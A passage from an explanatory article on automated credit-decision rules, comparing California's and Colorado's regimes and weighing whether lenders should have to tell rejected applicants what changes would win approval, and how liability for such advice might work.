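From the same day, businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules let people request information about the system's logic and how the business used its output to reach a decision about them. This information again concerns the reasons for the decision, and the rules do not require the business to identify a change that would have reversed it or to give advice.

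California's rules cover fewer decisions than Colorado's law. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter reads each application and makes a real choice with the help of a model's score, Colorado's law can apply because the score may have materially influenced the choice, but California's rules probably don't. Zweifel-Keegan adds that California's rules bind only the businesses that the state's privacy law covers.

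They also help few people who apply to a bank for credit. The privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and credit-reporting laws already govern, so a Californian whom a bank turns down will mostly rely on the ECOA and the FCRA. Colorado's Act covers some kinds of data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026).

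### Whether to require advice

These laws mainly entitle applicants to true reasons for a refusal and to the correction of errors in their files. If the file is accurate and the lender gave the correct reasons, an applicant may have received everything the law requires and still not know what to do next.

One argument for a duty to advise is that people will take the reasons as advice anyway, as participants in Tešić and Hahn's experiments tended to do. If a lender gives no advice, applicants are left to guess what to do, or to pay to be added to a stranger's credit account. The lender can also check with almost no effort whether its model would approve an altered application, while the applicant would have to apply again to find out.

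Regulation B already lets lenders tell applicants what they can do next to get credit. A lender may answer an application with a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and can put it in the same letter as the adverse action notice. If an application is incomplete, the lender can tell the applicant what is missing instead of refusing. The lender can do either without predicting what would happen if the applicant changed jobs or took a course.

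The main argument against a broader duty is that lenders seldom know what makes people repay. A law that required advice on improving would force them to present guesses, like the one about the budgeting course, as guidance. A lender could also steer applicants towards its own products, or fill the letter with friendly suggestions that distract from the reasons for its decision. Personalised advice may also differ between groups, as it did between men and women in Jabbari's experiments, which matters because the ECOA is an anti-discrimination law.

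Liability makes the choice harder, because advice can fail in several ways and the lender is not equally to blame for all of them. If a lender wrongly tells an applicant that its current model would approve them with a balance of $30,000, it could have caught the mistake by running the application with that balance, so making it pay for the applicant's wasted effort seems fair. If the statement was true but the lender has since retrained the model, its liability should depend on what it promised. An expiry date in the letter would settle most disputes of this kind.

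It is much harder to assign blame when someone follows advice on improving and then defaults. Even advice with a 95% chance of success fails for one person in twenty, so a single default does little to show that the advice was bad. A court could ask only whether the lender had reasonable evidence for the advice when it gave it. The court would then have to examine the lender's causal model, despite the uncertainty about hidden common causes and untested borrowers.

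Liability rules would also affect the advice lenders give. If lenders were liable for bad advice but had no duty to give any, they would be safest saying nothing. If they had to give advice but were never liable for it, they could send everyone the same sentence about paying bills on time. If they had to give advice and were liable for it, a cautious lender would ask for more than it needed, such as 230 points when 200 is enough. The margin would protect applicants against a later change in the model, but it would also require more effort from them and might discourage those who could have reached 200.

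A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require lenders to test a few changes that they can check themselves, such as a smaller loan, a longer term or a corrected record, and to tell the applicant which changes would bring approval and how long that would remain true. Advice about other changes in the applicant's life could remain voluntary, provided that the lender labels it as advice, keeps it separate from the reasons for denial, and says whether it is meant to raise the score or to make the loan easier to repay. This duty would do little for an applicant who could get approval only by earning more, but they would at least learn that a smaller loan would not be enough.
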